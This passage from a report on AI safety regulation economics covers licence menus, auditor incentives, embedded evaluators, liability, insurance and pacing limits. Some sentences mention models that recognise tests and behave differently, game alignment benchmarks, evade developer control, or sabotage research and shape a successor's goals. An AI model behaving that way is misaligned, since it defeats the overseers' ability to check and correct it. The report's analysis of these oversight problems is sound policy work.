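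1. The regulator sets a requirement that classes every possible pattern of performance as compliant or non-compliant.
2. It offers a menu of licences. Each one links what the provider may charge to its test results, up to a market-wide cap *R*.
3. A provider that wants to enter the market pays a fee *C* and chooses a licence.
4. No licence on the menu may give a non-compliant provider expected earnings above *C*.
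5. Every compliant provider must be able to find at least one licence on which it expects to earn more than *C*.

If the menu meets the last two conditions, compliant providers enter and the others stay out. Under the simplest licence, a provider receives the cap if its model passes a test and nothing if it fails. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the values in one of the experiments, an unsafe provider stays out as long as its chance of passing is no more than 15/250, or 6%. A safe provider with an 80% chance of passing expects 200 in return for its fee. The burden of proof is on the provider, because it has to risk its own money on its model passing.

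When evidence arrives gradually, the licence can work like a series of bets. The provider's allowance starts at *C*, and after each test case the regulator multiplies it by

$$1 + \lambda\,(h - \tau)$$

where *h* is the score on that case, *τ* is the required average and *λ* is the stake that the provider chooses. Suppose the requirement is a 90% pass rate, a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and the stake is 1. Each pass then raises the allowance by 10% and each failure cuts it by 90%. A provider with a true pass rate of exactly 90% breaks even on average. At 97%, the allowance grows by an average of 7% per case until it nears the cap. A provider below 90% expects to lose money at any stake.

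### Requirements that no licence can enforce

Singh and colleagues prove that a suitable menu exists if and only if the non-compliant patterns form a closed, convex set. The set is convex if any random mixture of non-compliant patterns is also non-compliant, and closed if it includes its boundary.

Suppose models A and B are both non-compliant, and a provider answers each query with A with probability *λ* and with B otherwise. On any licence *π*, its expected earnings are the weighted average of what the two models would earn separately:

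$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}[\pi] = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_A[\pi] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_B[\pi] \le C$$

If neither model can recover the fee, a mixture of the two can't either. So if a regulator's requirement counts the mixture as compliant but neither model on its own, the regulator must either exclude a compliant provider or admit a non-compliant one. This conflict never arises when the non-compliant set is closed and convex, because some licence always separates a compliant provider from everything in the set.

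Many natural requirements fail this test. Suppose a medical model must be at least 65% accurate for both men and women. Model A is 90% accurate for men and 50% for women, and model B is the reverse, so neither complies. A provider that switches between them at random is 70% accurate for both groups and complies without improving either model. Safety checklists usually have the same weakness, because a provider is non-compliant if it fails any one item. A regulator can ban all such mixtures, but this excludes some compliant providers. It can instead set a requirement for average accuracy, which is 70% in all three cases here. That requirement is enforceable but no longer protects the worse-served group.

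The experiments illustrate the theory on small problems. In one, a provider mixed three prohibited patterns of results in equal parts. A regulator who compared the mixture with each pattern separately granted a licence. When the regulator also prohibited every mixture of the patterns, the provider had no reason to enter.

Another experiment used photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so an ordinary model often relied on the background. Singh and colleagues treated that model as non-compliant and compared it with one trained to do well on whichever group of images it handled worst. The regulator used the first 300 test images to set its baseline. After that, the compliant model's allowance rose to the cap of 250, while the other model never recovered its fee of 15. The results differed because of hard cases such as waterbirds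 on land. A third experiment, on equal treatment of two groups, used an imperfect measure of unfairness. The measure kept non-compliant providers out but also discouraged some that were close to the limit.

Applying this to catastrophic risk is harder. A few hundred test cases give little evidence about a failure that might occur once in millions of uses. The theory also depends on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use, and some models can recognise a test. Singh and colleagues consider one provider at a time, so their licences do not address the temptation to cut safety because a rival is ahead. Their result is most useful for checking draft rules, since it identifies requirements that no fee or licence could enforce perfectly.

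### Who pays the auditor

An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits has a reason not to find problems. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law already required certain industrial plants to hire an environmental auditor. Their experiment covered 473 plants for two years. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the auditors' readings. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

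Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Independent measurements showed that 59% did, so the auditors had reported at most one violator in eight. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

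Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reductions came from the worst polluters, which were also the plants most likely to face severe penalties from the regulator. Better audits changed the plants' conduct because the regulator was ready to act on the results.

In the inspection calculation, a compromised auditor raises the penalty needed to deter cheating. If *p* is only 0.12 and *f* is still 0.02, that penalty rises from 50 to 140. The experiment can't show how much each reform contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Applying its results to AI also needs care, because a technician can repeat a reading of smoke from a chimney, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for the risk from a frontier model.

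AI developers have so far adopted few of these reforms. In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding tool, so it has a commercial relationship to protect. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such work and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report.

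Karpf compares the proposed arrangement with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal. He also argues that an evaluator who works beside the company's employees and does the same work for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. Someone who hopes to be hired has a reason to be agreeable. A waiting period before an evaluator could join the company might solve this problem, but random assignment would not.

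### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei considers Anthropic's commitment to give embedded evaluators employee-like access the key step in making promises about pacing verifiable. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "great idea" and said his company would do the same.

Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that their access resembles that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

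OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced agreements with four organisations. Each agreement covers a defined subject, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and any request for further access.

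| Evaluator and developer | Subject and access | Particular terms on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessment, with six staff and access like that of internal assessors | No veto; Anthropic can redact within set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine controls; six staff for four months | No redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |
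| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring of training by examining models' internal workings | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the access Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the pledge, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. The programme's restrictions matter particularly for pacing, because a developer that breaks a limit on speed will do so first with internal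 models, and Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about those.

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what outsiders can add to a developer's own risk assessment. In May, METR (2026) examined the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, but found the published argument inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

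Anthropic has kept more of the evidence secret as it has given reviewers more access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR after seeing only the company's internal report. The terms at that time let Anthropic veto the whole review, but it redacted nothing. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much deeper access and Anthropic had no veto, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate concern in a race, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, because outsiders can't check whether a particular redaction was necessary.

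The agreements partly address this. METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights. They let readers treat a refusal as evidence, as buyers do when a seller withholds information about a product. That evidence is weak if a developer redacts large amounts for ordinary commercial reasons, because readers then can't distinguish a suspicious redaction from the rest. An arbitrator with no stake in the company could make redactions more credible. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's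 board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted report, but that committee is still part of the organisation under review.

Publishing evidence can also provide some of the check on evaluators that repeated readings provided in Gujarat. Cotra argues that if evaluators must explain their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which of them are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

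None of this gives evaluators power over a developer. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Karpf adds that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, are in the banks only because governments require it. In the inspection calculation, these agreements raise *p*, but *F* is still whatever the developer loses in reputation. A developer that expects an embarrassing report can also end the arrangement, although doing so would itself be informative. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. These measures remove financial ties, but the evaluator still depends on the developer for access.

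### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Employees often know about a broken promise long before an inspector does. If an inspector has a 30% chance of discovering cheating and there is an independent 20% chance that an employee will report it, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. The penalty needed to deter cheating then falls from 50 to about 33, provided that employees' reports don't lead to more false accusations.

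An employee who speaks up takes a personal risk, while the benefit goes mostly to other people. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, reduces that risk. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and from using contracts to silence them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep whoever made the report informed about the investigation. The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a problem may have less protection, and an embedded evaluator employed by an outside organisation appears not to be covered.

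SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours. Both laws allow fines for failing to report.

A duty to report incidents asks developers to give evidence against themselves. Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer *K* in lost trust and extra scrutiny. If it hides the incident, outsiders find out with probability *q*, and it then loses *K* and pays a further penalty *F* for concealment. Reporting is the better choice when

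$$K \le q\,(K+F), \qquad \text{or} \qquad F \ge \frac{1-q}{q}\,K$$

If *K* is 10 and outsiders discover one hidden incident in four, the penalty for concealment must be at least 30. Doubling a developer's loss from an honest report also doubles the penalty needed, so a government that punishes every reported incident severely may hear about fewer of them. US aviation regulators therefore waive fines for many unintentional violations that pilots promptly report to a confidential system run by NASA. SB 53 similarly keeps incident reports out of public records and has the state publish anonymised summaries. Confidentiality reduces the loss from reporting, but it also prevents customers and job candidates from rewarding the safer companies.

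### When measured safety displaces real safety

Tying rewards to what inspectors can see may draw effort away from what they can't. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, considers a worker with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a stronger reward for the measured ones reduces effort on the rest. For example, teachers paid by test scores may spend less time on anything the tests leave out. When tasks compete in this way, the best contract can be a fixed wage, with no reward for measured results.

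Suppose a developer's safety team has 100 hours to divide between standard tests, which an auditor can count, and open-ended investigation, which can't be counted. Suppose also that the team's contribution to safety is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each, so both are necessary. A team that cares only about safety divides its time equally and contributes 50. Now suppose the developer also gains 0.75, in the same units, for each hour of standard testing. It now does best with 80 hours of tests and 20 of investigation. The auditor sees testing rise by 60%, while the contribution to safety falls from 50 to 40.

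The reward might still be worthwhile if it persuaded the developer to put more total effort into safety. At the same 80–20 split, the team would need 125 hours to contribute 50 again. So in this example, whether measured safety displaces real safety depends partly on whether total effort grows by more than a quarter. A crude rule could hardly make things worse at a developer that was doing almost nothing before, but it could at one that already took safety seriously.

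The danger is greater with AI because the model being measured can adapt to the measure. Cotra notes that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. A developer could raise its scores without making its model safer, even if it did not intend to deceive anyone.

Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests attaching weaker rewards to poor measures, which is a reason not to let a developer release a model merely because it passed a fixed set of tests. The analysis does not justify abandoning inspection, because a fixed wage works only if the worker has some other motive to do the job well, and competition can overwhelm that motive in a developer. Inspectors can also make unmeasured work easier to see. Embedded evaluators who read training records, talk to staff and choose their own questions can notice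 that nobody is investigating strange results, even when the model has passed every required test. Their judgement is harder to game than a checklist, but it is also harder for others to check, and a regulator would find it difficult to base a large penalty on it.

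## Making developers pay for the risks they create

A regulator can also charge developers for the risks they create and let each developer decide how much risk to take. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed charges of this kind in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). A Pigouvian charge equals the harm an activity does to everyone else, so a company that has to pay it continues the activity only if the benefit to the company exceeds that harm. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment applies the same principle to auctions.

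In the two-lab example, at risks of 20% and 40%, a lab that goes fast gains 14 and causes its rival to lose 34. Any charge above 14 would make both labs careful, but the Pigouvian charge equals the rival's loss of 34. The choice of charge matters when the regulator doesn't know how much a lab gains from speed. A lab that gained 40 would pay the 34 and go fast, and the two labs together would be better off by 6. These figures exclude harm to the public. If the public would also lose 500 in a disaster, each fast lab adds 20 percentage points to the risk and 100 to the public's expected loss, so the charge should be 134.

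To set a Pigouvian charge, the regulator has to estimate the risk, which the developer usually knows better. Liability avoids this problem because the developer pays only after it has done harm. A developer with a 1% chance of causing harm of 100,000 expects to pay 1,000 in damages, the same amount as the charge. It can calculate this from its own estimate of the risk, without reporting that estimate to anyone.

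### Firms that cannot pay

Liability works this way only if the developer can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses firms whose assets are worth less than the damages they might owe. Suppose the developer in the last example is worth only 100. Society's expected loss is still 1,000, but the developer can lose at most 100, so its expected payment is 1.

Let *x* be the firm's spending on precautions, *p*(*x*) the resulting chance of an accident, *D* the harm and *A* the firm's assets. The firm chooses *x* to minimise

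$$x + p(x)\,\min(D, A)$$

while society would want it to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*D*. A precaution that costs 10 and halves the risk would save society 500 on average. It would save the firm only 0.5, so the firm does without it. A firm worth 2,000 would find the same precaution just worth buying, although it could pay only 2% of the harm. Large companies may therefore take cheap precautions even when they couldn't cover the whole loss, but they will still skip many expensive ones that society would want.

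The problem is worse for the largest disasters. In the two-lab example, a disaster leaves both labs with nothing, so they could not pay damages and liability would not change their choices. Human extinction would also leave no one to bring a lawsuit.

The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages when an AI system caused a small harm in a way that could have been catastrophic. If such near misses were ten times as likely as the catastrophe, a court could add a tenth of the catastrophe's cost to the damages for each one, or 10,000 in the example. A firm worth 100 still couldn't pay, but a firm worth somewhat more than 10,000 could, and would then face the whole expected cost of 1,000. The remedy works only if near misses happen and courts can judge how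 much worse they might have been.

### Compulsory insurance

A government can also require developers to carry insurance, as many governments do with drivers. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that this requirement tends to improve safety if insurers can observe how careful a firm is, but tends to weaken the firm's incentive to be careful if they can't.

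An insurer has to charge at least 1,000 to cover a 1% risk of 100,000 in harm. If it can see that the firm has bought the precaution that halves the risk, it can lower the premium by 500, and the firm will spend 10 to save 500. If the insurer can't see this, the premium is the same either way, and the firm has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because it would no longer lose its 100 in an accident.

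A premium of 1,000 would also keep many firms worth 100 out of the business. That is a good result if their work is worth less than the harm it risks, but Shavell warns that such requirements can also exclude firms whose work is worthwhile.

Insurers could learn about an AI developer's precautions from embedded evaluators, but they have no past catastrophes to base premiums on. A large enough disaster would bankrupt the insurer too. The United States faced a similar difficulty with nuclear power. US law requires reactor operators to buy private insurance, makes all of them contribute after a serious accident at any reactor, and limits the industry's total liability. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial stake in its rivals' safety, but a limit on liability would leave the public to bear the largest losses.

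### How large a fine has to be

Existing fines are far too small to act as a Pigouvian charge. New York's RAISE Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

Revenue isn't profit, and Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. Still, if complying lost a developer even a little business, paying the fine could be cheaper. If reporting an incident cost Anthropic 1% of one day's revenue, or about $1.8 million, it would lose more than the maximum fine. Not reporting would then be cheaper even if the state were certain to discover the violation. A fine this small could also come to look like a fee for breaking the rule, as the Haifa day-care fine may have done.

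New York's fine is for failing to publish or report information, and a developer that causes harm can also face lawsuits and lose customers. Still, a fine that rises with revenue would remain a deterrent as companies grow. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for providers of general-purpose models. If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a full year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

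### Rules for the developer or for its customers

Frontier developers sell their models to other companies, which adapt them for hospitals, law firms or banks. A regulator has to decide which of these companies must meet a safety standard. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that imposing a weak standard on the wrong company can make the final product less safe.

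In their model, a general-purpose developer chooses how much to invest in safety and performance, and a specialist then builds on the result. To make their basic example easier to follow, we can leave out performance and multiply the numbers by 100. Each point of safety in the finished product then earns 1 in revenue, which the two companies split equally. A company that adds *x* points of safety pays *x*²/100.

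| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Finished product must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Developer's model must reach 40 | 40 | 25 | 65 | 16.5 | 26.3 |
| Model must reach 50 and product 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

Without a rule, each company adds safety until the next point would cost more than the 0.5 it brings in, and the product reaches a safety level of 50. Requiring a minimum of 40 lowers the product's safety to 40. The developer now knows that the specialist will have to reach the minimum with or without its help, so it stops working on safety, saving 6.25 in costs and losing only 5 in revenue. Any other minimum between 37.5 and 50 also lowers safety. A minimum above 50 improves it, provided the specialist doesn't leave the market.

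Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs take this quadratic form and both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation, some weak rule on the specialist backfires. In their simulations, the effect persisted even when the companies could renegotiate how they split the revenue. A rule on the developer alone never backfires.

In the last row of the table, a rule doubles safety and raises both companies' profits. Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the revenue from it, so both do too little. Both would gain if each added 50 points, but neither can trust the other to do so without a rule that binds them both.

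*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one provider that sells several competing firms access to its model, and finds no backfiring. When the model makes a costly mistake, such as giving bad advice about cancelling a holiday, the firm that used it bears the loss. The provider benefits from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model.

Competition generally pushes the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because bargaining over fees gives it only part of what its safety work is worth to the firms. Suppose the provider and the firms have equal bargaining power, the firms pay a flat subscription, and the benefit of the provider's safety data rises with the square root of its quantity. The provider then collects about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's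 profit, by Tsoy's formulas, as long as the firms also do their own safety work. The provider invests even less if it charges by the token, a small unit of text.

In this model, the firms do whatever safety work is needed to reach their preferred level, so they do more if the provider does less. A rule on the firms therefore raises safety if it is strict but changes nothing if it is weak. A rule on the provider makes the final product safer only if it requires more than the firms would have reached themselves, though a milder rule can still raise the industry's profit because one provider's work benefits every firm. Subsidies for safety work and larger fines for accidents can also raise safety, but very strict rules may drive the provider out of the market or lead firms not to use AI.

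The two models give different results mainly because their downstream companies behave differently. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds 25 points however little the developer has done, unless a rule requires the specialist to add more. A weak rule therefore lets the developer shift work to the specialist. In Tsoy's model, the downstream firms make up the shortfall even without a rule, so the provider gains nothing new from one.

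Before regulating only the companies that use AI, a regulator should therefore ask whether those companies already make up for a developer's neglect. They may do so when a model gives bad legal advice, because that loses them customers. They are much less able, and have less reason, to correct a model that could help someone build a weapon or that evades its developer's control. This favours putting rules about catastrophic risk on the developer, although neither economic model was built to answer that question. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophes, and in both economic models companies value safety only for the money it earns or saves them.

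### Charges and limits

If a regulator knew everyone's costs, a charge on risk and a limit on risk could produce the same result. Martin Weitzman compared the two in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) for a regulator that doesn't know them. With a charge, the regulator can't be sure how much risk developers will create, and with a limit, it can't be sure how much compliance will cost them.

Suppose the regulator wants developers to reduce risk. Let *σ*² be the variance of its error about the marginal cost of doing so, *C″* the rate at which that cost rises with each further reduction, and |*B″*| the rate at which the benefit of each further reduction falls. The expected advantage of a charge over a limit, a formula that Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, sets out in lecture slides, is

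$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\,(C'')^2}\,\bigl(C'' - |B''|\bigr)$$

If *σ*² is 100, *C″* is 1 and |*B″*| is 0.2, a charge does better than a limit by 40. If |*B″*| is 5 instead, a limit does better by 200. Under a charge, the regulator's mistake about costs leaves risk reduction about 10 units above or below the target in both cases, which does little harm in the first case but a great deal in the second.

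Greenhouse gases resemble the first case. One year's emissions make little difference to the total in the atmosphere, so it doesn't matter much if companies emit somewhat more than planned that year. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, estimated that a price on emissions would bring several times the expected net benefit of a quantity limit.

Frontier AI may be closer to the second case. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, there is no danger until a developer passes the safety threshold, so a small excess can matter a lot. Developers may also change their behavior suddenly as a charge rises. In the two-lab example, a charge of 13 changes nothing and a charge of 15 makes both labs careful, so a regulator that sets the charge slightly too low could lose the whole benefit.

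Uncertainty about how dangerous AI is does not appear in the formula, so it gives no reason to prefer a limit unless it is correlated with uncertainty about costs. The case for a limit depends instead on how quickly the danger rises as developers go further. The formula is also an approximation for modest deviations from a target, so it is less reliable for catastrophes.

### Four ways to slow development

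The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes four kinds of limit that the American government could place on AI companies:

| Limit | Example | What auditors must check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves customers | That nobody is training better models | Companies can stockpile data and improve efficiency for later |
| Compute floors | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | How companies use their computing power | Safety research can also improve capabilities |
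| Lag on research models | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models do AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company each month | The risk itself | Assessors' judgements are subjective and open to pressure |

A government could start with a pause, which needs the least preparation, then move to compute floors or a lag, and eventually to a risk ceiling. Under the compute floors, companies would have to publish their safety research. This would discourage them from disguising capability research as safety work, because rivals would share the benefit of research the company paid for. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5%, in case companies waste the compute, and raising it once the rules work.

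The lag would slow development most if AI systems were rapidly improving their successors. It would also give a new model less opportunity to sabotage AI research or to shape the next model's goals to match its own.

The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run risk ceiling would be best, because it gives companies credit for every way of reducing danger. A company could meet it by using a less efficient but safer design, or by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. A ceiling of 1% a month is still very lax. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that could destroy an aircraft. A ceiling also gives assessors a lot of discretion, which a government could abuse to punish a company it disliked. Compute floors are cruder but harder to abuse, because they apply the same percentages to everyone.

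### What a year of delay buys

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares versions of these limits and finds that the best choice depends on how much protection comes from safety research. Its scenario again uses the AI Futures Project's figures of 18 months for a full-speed takeoff and a 75% chance of catastrophe. It allows at most 12 months of delay, the Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if American development stopped.

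As in Weitzman's comparison, each rule fixes one thing and leaves another uncertain. Compute floors fix the pace of development, so the risk is higher than expected if safety research turns out to be unproductive. A ceiling fixes the monthly risk, so unproductive research lengthens the delay instead. A ceiling that causes a 12-month delay at the productivity Gan assumes would cause a delay of 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter of it.

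Gan also adjusts each rule so that it always delays development by 12 months at most. These are the resulting changes in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points:

| Rule | Assumed productivity | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | −58.6 | −34.7 | −15.3 |
| Pause, with research computing power moved to safety | −54.8 | −35.0 | −20.8 |
| Pause, with all computing power serving customers | −12.3 | −8.2 | −6.4 |
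| Risk ceiling | −10.5 | +20.8 | +24.5 |
| Lag on research models | −6.8 | +6.4 | +12.1 |

A risk ceiling can raise the total risk because Gan's lab develops at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, and only then slows down and moves computing power to safety. By then its models are already dangerous, and it operates them for many more months. A monthly ceiling also limits total risk only loosely. Gan's main ceiling of 4.9% a month for all companies together would allow up to a 77% chance of catastrophe over 30 months.

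A lab could meet the same ceiling much more safely. Under a policy Gan calls learn-then-replay, it devotes all its computing power to safety research for the first year, then follows its original development path a year late. Because computing power quadruples in that year, the lab needs only an eighth of it for capability research, instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 2%. But customers receive nothing for 30 months, and the total value of services over five years falls by 13%. A shorter version starts with seven and a half months of safety research and reduces that value by only 4.1%, but leaves a risk of 8%. A regulator who sets a ceiling therefore also needs to consider how companies will comply.

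If safety research is too slow, a regulator can't keep both promises under any rule. Without safety research, the final model in Gan's scenario would be 57 times as dangerous each month as the ceiling allows, so research must halve the danger almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole task takes about 17 months. If research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the task would take more than the 30 months available. Learn-then-replay works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't show whether a regulator can keep both promises.

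Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree about when delay is most useful. The AI Futures Project dislikes constant compute floors because they add most of the extra time early, when AI is weaker. It would rather slow down later, when better models could help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, early research is more valuable because its results protect every later model, and a 12-month safety pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If safety research became three times as productive during the takeoff and half of the early knowledge stopped being useful, the best time to pause would be after about nine months.

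Nobody has measured how well safety knowledge carries over to stronger models, or how much a month of research reduces the danger. If safety research achieved nothing, the compute floors would raise the risk by 5 points and the lag would raise it by 17, because companies would spend longer operating dangerous models. Gan's figures also assume that companies obey the rules and that assessors can measure the risk.

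### Rewards for safety

Governments can pay labs to be careful instead of charging them for taking risks. In the two-lab example, paying each careful lab 15 would have the same effect on their choices as charging 15 for going fast. But if both labs are then careful, the payments cost the government 30, while the charge costs it nothing. Payments also make the industry more profitable, which may attract new competitors.

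Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, prefers rewards partly because American politicians are more likely to accept them. His proposals include tax credits for safety research, discounts for customers who buy certified systems, preference in government contracts, and a presidential medal. He compares the tax credit to the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged drug companies to work on rare diseases. Those companies already had plenty of money, and the credit changed how they spent it. Arbel sees a similar problem in how AI developers use their resources. He says OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of its computing power and gave it 1% to 2%.

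The main difficulty is defining safety research. Arbel acknowledges that companies can present ordinary improvements as safety work, but thinks they have little reason to cheat for a modest credit when they already spend so much on capabilities. This argument is weaker for a credit large enough to change their behaviour. The Institute for Progress avoids part of the problem by proposing incentives that apply only once automated AI research passes a defined risk threshold. These incentives would encourage companies to move resources to safety or to new uses of existing AI.

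*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, models how the price of computing power affects safety when developers divide their spending between safety and performance. When the developers were identical, raising that price improved safety only if performance increased faster with scale than safety did. Subsidising a developer much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually helped, but subsidising one that was only slightly more safety-conscious often made a disaster more likely.

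*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein et al., 2024) proposes a contest in which developers submit models to a regulator. The regulator rejects any model below a minimum standard and rewards those that are safer than their competitors. This is an all-pay auction, because losers don't recover what they spent on safety. The contest gives developers a reason to exceed the minimum, but it relies on a measure of safety that they can't easily game.

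### Sharing the prize

Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI. Its effect on a race depends on who receives the money. Suppose the winner in the two-lab example gives *w* of its prize of 100 to the loser. At risks of 20% and 40%, a lab that speeds up against a careful rival expects 64 − 0.48*w*, so it gains nothing by speeding up once *w* is at least about 29. The same amount is enough to make being careful the better response to a fast rival.

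If the winner instead gives part of the prize to the public, every payoff in the example shrinks by the same percentage, so going fast is still the dominant strategy, even if the public receives 90%. Such a windfall clause may spread the benefits of AI fairly, but it slows the race only if developers value money given to the public or have something else to lose in a disaster.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a mechanism that combines a charge with a reward and requires no government to enforce it. A matchmaker helps labs find partners with whom to share data, computing power and designs. Cooperation makes the labs more valuable but also speeds up AI, so the matchmaker charges a fee equal to the expected damage from the speedup and spends it on alignment research. Kapelko proves that, under certain conditions, this research eventually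 eliminates the situations in which labs race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off.

Those conditions are hard to meet. The matchmaker's fee must be lower than the cost of arranging a partnership without it, and labs that bypass it must expect to lose valuable future deals. The alignment research must also do little to advance capabilities. If too much of the money also advances capabilities, arranging more deals can't get safety ahead of them.

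The fee itself may be the largest obstacle. By Kapelko's formulas, a typical pair of labs will pay it only if their average value *V* satisfies

$$V > \frac{\lambda}{\mu}\,e^{-\lambda\tau}\,D$$

where *λ* is the rate at which safety research makes AI safer, *μ* is the growth rate of the labs' value, *τ* is the time spent on safety research before release, and *D* is the cost of a disaster. If both rates are 10% a year and the research lasts five years, each lab must be worth about 61% of the cost of the disaster. For a disaster costing $100 trillion, that is $61 trillion. Kapelko assumes that labs would gain far more from cooperation than they paid in fees, but for a catastrophe of that size, a fee that covered the full damage would drive them away. A smaller fee might keep them in the scheme, but they would then be paying for only part of the danger they added.

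## Conditional agreements among companies

Developers can also bind one another by contract, without waiting for a government to impose charges or limits. A lab that promises to be careful regardless of what its rivals do may lose to them. A conditional commitment removes that danger because it takes effect only if specified rivals make the same promise.

### Careful if the other signs

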